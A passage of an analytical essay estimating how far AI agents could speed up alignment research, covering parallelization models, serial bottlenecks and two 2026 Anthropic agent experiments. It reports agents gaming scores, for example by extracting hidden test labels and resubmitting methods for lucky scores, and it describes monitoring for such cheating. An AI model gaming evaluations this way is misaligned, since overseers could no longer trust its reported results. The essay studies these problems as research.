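That range depends on the AI systems being as good as expert researchers and costing about as much to run as today's systems. The 500,000 tokens are what models wrote in up to eight hours, whether or not the result matched a day of an expert's work. A company that used all 20 million for research would have no capacity left for its customers.

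*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing about ten words a second. Forethought expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. If three words take about four tokens, OpenAI's 10¹³ tokens a day would already be enough for about nine million copies at that speed. Since the copies work around the clock, each would do more than two researcher-days of work a day, so nine million copies would amount to 20 million researcher-equivalents.

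Forethought warns that the first systems able to do all of an expert's work might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, 10 million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts. If the ratio were 3,000 to one, 1% of those systems would do the work of 33 researchers, about 6% of today's field.

Forethought expects the cost to fall quickly after that. It roughly estimates that AI software now doubles in efficiency every six months, and might double every month or two once AI does all the research. Going from 33 researcher-equivalents to 24,000 takes nine and a half doublings, which would take nearly five years at the current pace or about 10 to 19 months at the faster one. So a company might have to wait a year or more after its systems first match experts before it could afford to run enough of them.

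Only part of the workforce would work on alignment. If a company gave alignment 1% of the supply that Chan and colleagues estimate, that would be 20,000 to 2 million researcher-equivalents, with a central estimate of 200,000. The 1% is an illustration, since the company would decide the share.

### From labour to progress

Economists often assume that the pace of research depends on the number of researchers like this:

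rate of progress ∝ N^λ

Here N is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 the same doubling speeds progress up by only 41%, and at λ = 0.3 by only 23%. Economists call this shortfall the "stepping on toes" effect, because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for one another.

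The formula that Chan and colleagues use also includes how much harder new ideas become to find as a field advances. This makes no difference when comparing two workforces of constant size on the same stretch of research, because the work gets harder for both. The speed-up over today's field is therefore

speed-up = (N / 600)^λ

and the number of researchers needed for a given speed-up is

N = 600 × speed-up^(1/λ)

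The table shows how many researchers a 40-fold speed-up requires, and how much faster research would go with 1% of the supply.

| λ | Researchers needed for a 40-fold speed-up | Speed-up with 20,000 | With 200,000 | With 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,000 | 33 | 333 | 3,333 |
| 0.75 | 82,000 | 14 | 78 | 439 |
| 0.5 | 960,000 | 6 | 18 | 58 |
| 0.3 | 131 million | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 61 billion | 2 | 3 | 5 |

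A 40-fold speed-up would take about 5% of the central supply of 20 million at λ = 0.5, but more than six times that supply at λ = 0.3. A low λ also makes the size of the supply matter less. The highest supply estimate is 100 times the lowest, but at λ = 0.3 it gives a speed-up only four times as large.

These values of λ are illustrations, and published estimates vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many earlier estimates and found an average of about 0.2. They found some evidence of publication bias, and higher values in studies that measured research effort by labour. At 0.2, a 40-fold speed-up would take more researchers than there are people on Earth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, interpret the 0.2 average as a sign that research is hard to parallelize. They also describe how much such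 estimates depend on the choice of measures, such as whether output is measured by patents or economic productivity.

Using a value of 0.75, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a decade of rapidly growing AI research effort could bring as much technological progress as would be expected in more than 300 years without AI.

Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40, an average for three areas of AI research. Any value above 1 means that researchers help each other so much that doubling their number more than doubles the pace. At 1.40, only about 8,400 researchers could deliver a 40-fold speed-up. The figure comes from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), but they call such high values unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate λ on its own, and hope that its ratio to β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, is more reliable.

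This also weakens Chan and colleagues' forecast that the pace would be ten times as fast after 17 months. The time needed to reach that pace depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If both were half as large, their ratio would stay the same, but reaching that pace would take about 32 months.

None of these estimates measures alignment research. The average of 0.2 comes from studies that include comparisons between countries, so it is probably too low for AI researchers who work in one company and read each other's notes. Values of 0.5 and 0.75 both seem plausible, but 0.5 would require twelve times as many researchers as 0.75.

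### A ceiling on useful parallel work

These models can't hold for every size of workforce, because any λ above zero implies that enough researchers could make progress at any speed. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an infinite number of star researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments. Economists have also tested these models only on workforces that grew by a few per cent a year, far less than a jump from 600 researchers to 24,000.

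Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that only so many researchers can work usefully at once. Trammell, who is head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, compares research with manufacturing. A company that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least double its output, because it can do everything twice. But two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and then combine the results.

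Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". In his example, no number of engineers could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so the factory could use more engineers. For AI researchers, his example is software that coordinates teams of agents.

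Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing their work. Suppose that at most 20,000 researchers could work usefully on alignment at once. If λ is 0.75, research would go 14 times faster with 20,000 researchers, and no faster than that with 20 million.

The ceiling can rise as tools improve, and Trammell describes three possible outcomes for AI research that improves AI itself:

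- The ceiling rises at least as fast as the AI workforce grows. It never limits progress, and the standard forecasts hold.
- The ceiling rises faster than technology in general but more slowly than the workforce. Progress still accelerates explosively, but it takes longer.
- The ceiling rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

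For six months of alignment research, the initial limit on how much adding researchers can speed up the work probably matters more than how fast that limit rises in the long run. Nobody knows how high the initial limit is. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to divide the work, and says economists have barely studied the question.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a more gradual limit. A fast-growing AI workforce could first take the tasks that are easiest to divide, leaving less for each additional group of researchers to do. Eventually, adding researchers would barely help, and progress would depend on experiments that have to run one after another.

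Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when extra agents mostly duplicate work. Small experiments along these lines have had mixed results. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three of four tasks. On a programming contest problem, their average best score was 21% higher, but on a task that involved training a small language model, they did no better than one agent. They also slowed down, improving their contest score by only 1.2% in the second half of their budget.

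Letting the agents communicate helped on some tasks but didn't prevent the slowdown. On another problem, a team whose agents periodically discarded their work history finished 15% ahead of the parallel agents. So part of the slowdown came from how the agents worked rather than from the problem, and organising them better could raise the limit on how much they speed up the work.

*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to the scores of AI research agents and finds diminishing returns both to more agents and to more time. The formula assumes that enough agents would get a perfect score however little time they had, so its close fit over the range tested is no evidence against Trammell's ceiling.

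### Steps that take the same time for any number of researchers

Suppose a fraction s of the original time goes to steps that nobody can speed up, and everything else goes k times faster. The overall speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

The speed-up can't exceed 1 / s, however large k is. A 40-fold speed-up therefore requires the fixed steps to take less than 2.5% of the original time. Two decades of research would take six months at that speed, and fixed steps that took 2.5% of the original time would fill all six.

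If the fixed steps take three months, the other work has to go 79 times faster to fit into the remaining three. At λ = 0.5 that takes 3.7 million researchers, compared with 960,000 if there are no fixed steps. If the fixed steps take a year, the work as a whole can't go more than 20 times faster.

Training a leading model is one such step, and Chan and colleagues say it can take three months or more. Suppose a research plan involves training a large model from scratch, studying it, and then training an improved one. The two training runs alone would take up the six months. Researchers could instead keep improving a model they already trained, or find ways to train new ones faster, though Chan and colleagues say it's unclear how far this could go. Much alignment research needs only small models or brief further training of existing ones, so it may not face this limit.

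Fixed steps can also come from the AI researchers themselves. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that worked on training a small language model. The agents got through experiments only 2.18 times as fast with four chips running at once as with one, because they still needed as much time to think and handle data. By the formula above, that fixed part was about 28% of the original time, so even unlimited chips would make the work only 3.6 times faster unless the agents also thought faster.

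Work that AI can't do yet has the same effect. In Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. If people had to check results themselves, and checking took 5% of the time the research originally took, research could go at most 20 times faster.

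### Soares's case that some alignment work is serial

Nate Soares of MIRI argues that some alignment research has to happen in sequence. In his example, alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 split into separate pieces that each take one person five years, so 180 people could do them all in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. Today's researchers could put in 1,000 researcher-years in 20 months, but in this example they would still need 25 years to solve alignment.

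Soares considers theoretical work that depends on finding the right concepts to be the most clearly serial. He doubts that people could have produced anything like general relativity without someone spending years rethinking the subject. He says fields often build up around slightly wrong ideas until a new generation learns enough from them to find better ones. He thinks studying how current AI systems behave is easier to divide, because many people can make observations at the same time.

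One reader objected that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually serial. The reader argued that engineering is much easier to divide, citing the rapid progress of technology in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-defined engineering problem, but that large teams could do much of the remaining work once someone has figured out how to approach it.

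Another reader thought the argument applied only if alignment needs a comprehensive theory. If cruder methods are enough to align AI systems about as capable as people, those systems could help work out how to align the next ones, which is close to what proponents of automated alignment research hope for. The first steps would then depend less on slow theoretical work, but someone would still have to show that the cruder methods had worked.

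Soares's example uses invented numbers, and nobody has measured how much of alignment research is serial. But the example shows why adding researchers may help little. If one necessary piece takes 25 years of serial human thought, the research will take at least 25 years, however many researchers work on it at human speed.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical model. In the model, many agents can share routine machine learning work, such as tuning settings and optimising code, but new insights come in sequence, so adding agents doesn't speed them up. This result follows from how the model describes new work, not from measurements of researchers.

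### Whether alignment researchers add up

Soares also argues that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled researchers wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, a new researcher with a strong vision starts a new line of work and doesn't speed up anyone else's. For example, he says the research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent alignment researchers, don't help each other. He thinks support staff and like-minded colleagues might double such a researcher's pace. He has tried several ways to get research leaders to work in the same direction, without success.

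If every line of work took 30 years to succeed, starting more of them wouldn't produce a solution any sooner. Soares acknowledges that some would take less time than others, so more people should help a little. For example, suppose every line of work leads to a solution and is equally likely to take anything from 10 to 50 years. One researcher would take 30 years on average. With four researchers on separate lines, the fastest would take 18 years on average, and with 39 it would take 11. Adding another 24,000 researchers could save at most one more year.

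Soares bases his claim on his experience of a small field, where people choose what to work on. Copies of an AI system would share the same intuitions, and a company could assign thousands of them to one line of work, so their work might combine much better than the work of human research leaders does.

But similar copies would also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests this could matter even if every copy were as smart as Einstein, because a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers today's lack of variety among copies a severe limitation, but expects that further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. A company could then put 480 researchers on each of 50 different lines of work, or 24,000 in all. This would help only if each line could use that many.

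### Faster thinking and better coordination

The best reply to Soares is that AI researchers could think faster than people as well as outnumber them. *The Novelty Bottleneck* accepts that a year of serial insight could take only a few days for an AI system that thinks 100 times faster than a person. At that speed, Soares's 25 years would take three months. Fitting them into six months would require thinking 50 times faster than a person.

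Speed is also worth more than numbers when λ is below 1. If each researcher works v times as fast as a person, and nothing else slows the work down, the speed-up is

v × (N / 600)^λ

A company with 200,000 researcher-equivalents for alignment could divide the same labour in different ways. At λ = 0.5:

| Number of AI researchers | Speed of each | Speed-up of the field |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Same as a person | 18 |
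| 20,000 | 10 times a person | 58 |
| 2,000 | 100 times a person | 183 |

Chan and colleagues equate a person's eight-hour working day with 500,000 tokens, or about 17 tokens a second. An AI researcher 100 times as fast would have to produce about 1,700 tokens a second. Their supply estimate covers the total number of tokens a company can generate, and doesn't show that the company could run expert-level systems that fast.

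Faster thinking doesn't shorten training runs or human checks. If 5% of the original time can't be shortened, the 58-fold speed-up in the middle row falls to 15-fold, and two decades of research takes 16 months.

AI researchers may also coordinate better than humans. A new copy of an AI system doesn't depend on scarce mentors as a human newcomer does, because it can start with everything an existing copy has learned. Copies can also share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. AI researchers presumably won't leave to start rival companies either, which helps progress in some economic models.

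Better coordination could raise λ, the ceiling, or both. If it raised λ from 0.5 to 0.75, a 40-fold speed-up would take 82,000 researchers instead of 960,000. But estimates of λ come from studies of human research, so nobody knows its value for AI researchers who share their memories. Trammell accepts that the jump could be large, but argues that a company with a fast-growing AI workforce could still reach the new ceiling.

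### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. Economists often describe how far labour can replace computing power with a formula such as

speed-up = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the computing power for experiments and L is the labour, both as multiples of today's amounts. The halves give them equal weight. If ρ (rho) is negative, neither can fully replace the other. With ρ = −0.2 and no extra computing power, even unlimited labour can make research at most 32 times faster. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar limit of about 30 for AI software progress, even with unlimited superintelligent AI. With the same ρ and computing power, 200,000 researcher-equivalents, or 333 times the labour of today's field, would make research only eight times faster.

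The limit depends heavily on ρ. At −0.5 it is four, and at −0.1 it is about 1,000. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Nobody has settled whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, and the results depend on this. As Ho and Whitfill summarise them, labour and computing power can replace each other if experiments don't have to grow. If they do, the two are strong complements, and extra labour soon stops helping.

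Ho and Whitfill also consider a middle case, in which more labour always helps but less than it would with more computing power alongside it. They guess that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on computing power. On that basis, adding labour alone reduces its exponent to a third of λ. Even if λ were 1, a 40-fold speed-up would then take

600 × 40³ ≈ 38 million researchers

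which is nearly twice the whole central supply.

More efficient software could reduce the computing power each experiment needs, as Forethought argues. But Chan and colleagues note that this doesn't remove the limit by itself if experiments have to grow with the largest models, because the same improvements also let companies train larger models. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI researchers could reuse existing data, and that having so many researchers would give companies a strong reason to pay for more experiments.

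Computing power can be increased faster for alignment research than for AI research as a whole. A company can't quickly get ten times as much computing power, but if alignment experiments use 1% of what it has, it can raise that to 10% by taking from other work. In Ho and Whitfill's middle case with λ = 1, 200,000 researcher-equivalents would make alignment research seven times faster with today's computing power, and 32 times faster with ten times as much.

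The company would also have to divide its chips between running experiments and running the AI researchers. *AutoScientists* recommends using only enough agents to keep the available experimental computing power in use. By that rule, a company with chips for 20,000 alignment experiments at a time would gain little from 200,000 AI researchers who each need to run one, though it could assign those without an experiment to theory.

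## What experiments with automated alignment researchers have measured

Converting AI labour into researcher-years requires knowing how much work AI agents must do to achieve what one full-time person does in a year. Estimates of computing supply can't provide this figure, because they assume that the agents already work as well as experts. Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 come closest to measuring it. In both, teams of agents worked on alignment problems that a computer can score, and the experimenters compared the agents' results with those of human researchers.

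### Nine agents on one problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports the first experiment, from April 2026. One of those colleagues, Jan Leike, made the largest of the claims about compressing alignment research into less time.

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems that understand a task better than they do. To study this in miniature, researchers have a weak model label training examples, then train a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. A good training method makes the strong model much better than its teacher. The score compares three levels of accuracy:

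performance gap recovered = (strong model trained by the method − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70% scores 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. Each agent had its own workspace and shared findings and code with the others. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the computing power for training.

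If a researcher-year is 2,000 hours and the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, or about 6% of a researcher-year. The agents put in 800 hours, or 40%, about seven times as much. But the people stopped at 0.23, and the exchange rate between agent hours and human hours depends on how much longer they would have needed to reach 0.97. Nobody knows whether that is another month or several years. The people were also adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the human team's code to start from.

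Two of the agents' best methods worked less well when Wen and colleagues applied them to mathematics and coding, adjusting only their settings. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the experiment, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human result. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding, where it relied on an ability that the strong model mostly lacked.

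The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The method improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the highest-scoring method may still be untested at that scale. The researchers suspect they drew too little information out of the larger model, and they tried only one way of doing so.

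Some agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On math, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others uncovered hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but they hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and agents found new ones after the old ones were blocked.

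### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment was much broader. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported on agents that looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. These included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy), and obeying instructions an attacker has hidden in a document (prompt injection).

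For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their findings before trying again.

The score measures the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that a method closes on each benchmark. These shares are combined using a geometric mean, so a method must improve results on every benchmark to score above zero. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

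The agents closed part of the gap on all ten failures, from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model games its goal instead of doing what the user wants. For every failure, their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held when Chen and colleagues applied the agents' methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also helped on almost every failure when another AI system invented new scenarios and held conversations of up to five turns with each model.

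These tests make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to pass particular benchmarks, and they are stronger evidence than the April experiment provided. The check on general abilities used so few test questions that it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Some of the methods may therefore have made the models safer partly at the expense of their usefulness.

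A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result, although the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Another experiment tested whether a model could help align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This took only about 2,400 training examples. But the figures cover only the ten failures Claude Sonnet 5 was working on, while Anthropic's alignment training has to address many others.

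### The human comparison in hours

For comparison, 28 people proposed 30 training methods for seven of the ten failures. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures.

They had up to eight hours for each of 30 ideas, or at most 240 hours in total, about an eighth of a researcher-year. A field of 600 people does 240 hours of work in 24 minutes. If the limit was eight hours per person instead, the 28 people had at most 224 hours, about a ninth of a researcher-year.

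The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the team of five overtook that idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

| Alignment failure | Human ideas | Hours until the agents overtook the best human idea | Gap closed by the agents' best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 14.5 | 67% |
| Deception | 6 | 9.7 | 82% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 7.4 | 26% |
| Social bias | 4 | 6.7 | 60% |
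| Power seeking | 1 | 3.5 | 41% |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 2.8 | 79% |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0.0 | 96% |

The average includes three failures for which no human idea got a valid score above zero. On reward hacking, for example, all five human ideas scored zero, so the first method the agents tried beat them. On the other four failures, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

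For those four failures, people submitted 20 ideas and spent at most eight hours on each, or at most 160 hours altogether. The agents needed 34.4 hours in total with five working at once, or 172 agent-hours. By this rough estimate, an agent got about as much done in an hour as a person did, or less if people didn't use their full eight hours.

At that rate, two decades of work by a field of 600 people, or 12,000 researcher-years, would take 24 million agent-hours. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. The work would therefore cost $96 million, excluding chips for experiments, or about $530 million at April's figure of $22 an hour. A large AI company could afford either, but these estimates hold only if agents would do as well on the rest of alignment research as they did on these four problems.

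### One attempt against many

The comparison is uneven even for these problems, because the people wrote down a method without ever seeing it run, while the agents trained a model, looked at the score and tried again. The agents tested about 150 methods per failure in at most 48 hours, or at least three an hour, so they had probably tried 20 or more before they beat the best human idea.

Having only one attempt is a particular disadvantage under this scoring rule. A human idea that improved three benchmarks and slightly worsened a fourth would score zero, even if its inventor could have fixed the problem in an afternoon. An agent could read the result and adjust the method. Chen and colleagues therefore take their result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine, on a scale people can't match, and not as a direct comparison.

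The agents' final scores are also somewhat too high, because each is the highest of many noisy measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by three points, the highest would be about eight points too high. An error of that size could explain much of the gap on sycophancy, where the best human idea scored 12% and the agents' best method 26%, but not the gap on jailbreaks, where the scores were 10% and 67%.

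Other features of the comparison favour the people. The estimate of one agent-hour per human hour counts only the time the agents took to match the people, and the agents kept improving afterwards. The people could also use AI assistants to find papers and write up their ideas, though the ideas had to be their own. However, researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than this group.

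A fairer test would give people the same chips and the same 48 hours, or score only the agents' first proposals. No one has published such a test for these problems, so an hour of agent work of this kind could be worth much more or much less than an hour of human work.

The two experiments also had different results on whether agents need people to choose their direction. In April, teams did much better when each agent started with a different vague suggestion, because agents without one all drifted towards similar ideas. In August, Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 that didn't. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, and the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Perhaps the shared survey of the literature had already given the agents enough to work with.

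In both experiments, though, people had already done an important part of the research by choosing the problem, deciding what would count as progress, and building tests that are hard to cheat. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every benchmark they considered. None of that time is included in the 112 or 240 human hours. Wen and colleagues expect designing hard-to-cheat tests to replace having ideas and trying them out as the main bottleneck.

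### Why tasks with a score come first

When each method gets a score, an agent can make up for poor judgement by trying more methods. It doesn't need to know in advance which of 150 will work if it can easily test them all. The score also lets people use the result without judging the reasoning behind each method.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute call such tasks "crisp", and call tasks "fuzzy" when experts may reasonably disagree about whether an answer is good. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment has more fuzzy tasks than research on making AI more capable. Capabilities researchers can run a benchmark to see whether a model has improved, but alignment researchers can't safely give a model the chance to do something terrible to see whether it would. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or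 experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results prove.

People make mistakes in that judgement too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AI systems to be harder to find. Training rewards the systems for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain are likely to be ones reviewers miss. Some will also be mistakes no person would make. In one of their examples, the file name an agent chooses for a scheming test reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

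Automated researchers that run on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw in a safety argument. All five would miss it about 0.2% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but could miss it nearly 30% of the time if they were copies with the same blind spot. Five researcher-years of checking by copies of one model might then be worth little more than one researcher-year.

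### Empirical and conceptual research

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate is "number-go-up" research, where the main question is whether some measurement improved. His examples from alignment are weak-to-strong generalisation and reducing the rate of reward hacking. Both Anthropic experiments are also of this kind.

In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people judge whether an experiment was informative and whether an explanation fits the data. Much alignment research works this way, and he calls it empirical alignment research. For example, researchers found that a model they had trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways too. No single score measures the value of that discovery, but other researchers can repeat the experiment and test explanations of it. Carlsmith is optimistic about automating such work because people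 have a good record of evaluating it.

Conceptual research is work that people have to evaluate mainly by thinking and arguing about it, because no experiment or proof can settle it in time. In alignment, this includes working out what it means for a system to be an agent, identifying ways AI could become dangerous, and deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a model is safe. The definition depends only on how people can check a result, so Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, even though it was a great conceptual advance. Physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

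Carlsmith points out that philosophers and political thinkers still disagree about very old questions, so human approval is a weak signal for training an AI system to do conceptual work. This makes it difficult to know when to trust the system's answers, but he doesn't conclude that AI will be bad at the work. Current models already seem to him better at philosophy than most clever undergraduates, and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments.

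How much this limits the claim that AI could do decades of alignment research in months depends on how much conceptual work alignment needs. Alignment researchers' views range from thinking conceptual work is almost irrelevant to thinking hardly anything else matters. Carlsmith expects it to be important for building safe superintelligence. He is cautiously optimistic that AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers could come mainly from more of the empirical work people already do.

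### Judgement as the bottleneck

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, March 2026) gives a more pessimistic estimate. It argues that AI is rapidly taking over the execution of research, so the bottleneck is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. For example, defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough that a test for it measures the right thing is part of the bottleneck, while running a standard set of tests on a new model is execution.

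Africa expected AI to automate nearly all clearly specified work within six to twelve months. Africa also predicted that using AI as a sparring partner would roughly double the speed of making questions precise, with no sudden jump within 18 months, or before September 2027. An AI system can suggest 20 ways to formalise a concern, but someone still has to recognise the one that captures it. Africa's team was considering five research agendas, and three of them still lacked the right precise questions.

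If making questions precise goes only twice as fast, a project that spends a fifth of its time on that work can go at most ten times faster overall, and one that spends half its time on it can go at most four times faster.

The twofold figure rests on the judgement of people in the field. Africa calls the quantitative evidence on this kind of work "thin" and asks readers to suggest benchmarks for it. The essay also lists developments that could quickly prove the figure wrong, such as better ways to check claims about alignment, or the discovery that good research taste mostly comes from searching through enough possibilities.

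Some later evidence supports that last possibility. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted better than people which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. In the April experiment, the agents also succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. But all these choices could be checked against a result, whereas choosing which alignment problem to work on may not produce one for years.

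One interpretability researcher came to think that judgement was less of an obstacle than it seemed. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, the researcher says they had believed a tenfold speed-up would require AI capable enough to be very dangerous. They still thought good ideas were the main bottleneck, but noticed that people testing their ideas spent most of their time running the same experiment with many different settings, studying the charts, and running it again. Agents could do much of this routine work. The researcher estimated that six to twelve months of work on better tools, without better models, would make the team's research three to five times faster than a year earlier, and that slightly more capable models could make it ten times faster.

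Two months later the researcher cut the estimate to between 1.5 and 2. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so experiments took more than three hours instead of less than one, and the results were harder to interpret. More of the work was now thinking hard about which experiment to run.

The researcher still believed that the original, pessimistic view was too low, but by a smaller margin. This is one person's guess about one project, but it shows how much the answer can change as a single project moves to its next stage. Both Anthropic experiments used mostly small models and quick tests, so their results are probably closer to the researcher's first estimate than to the second.

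### AI labour already inside a researcher-year

The amount of work in a human researcher-year isn't fixed, because people now do much of their research with AI. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. These figures cover AI development as a whole, and Anthropic hasn't published a separate figure for alignment.

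If those percentages measure the amount of work done, and people did the other 74% in August, the total was 1.35 times what people contributed. This doesn't show that AI made research 35% faster, because agents may have done jobs that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, and people also used AI in their own 74%.

METR tried to measure AI assistance's effect on progress directly. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of that increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI assistance made progress about 1.7 times faster.

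The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and is 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

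This assessment is also about AI development in general. Most of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it probably applies more to alignment research that tries to improve a measurable score than to conceptual work.

Researchers' own estimates are not conclusive evidence of how much AI helps them. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and question framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions a fourfold gain in staff productivity that Anthropic has reported. The post's guess is that people would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to double. If that is right, a researcher-year can contain several times as much labour as before and still produce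 less than twice the progress.

Anyone making a compression claim therefore has to say whether the human baseline includes AI assistance, and from what date. The count of 600 people dates from September 2025, before much of this change. By December 2026 the field had perhaps 750 people. If AI assistance made each of them 1.5 to 2 times as productive as a researcher in September 2025, they would do as much work in a year as 1,125 to 1,500 of those earlier researchers. Two decades of work for the 2025 field, or 12,000 researcher-years, would then take the 2026 field 8 to 11 years, before counting any research that agents do on their own.
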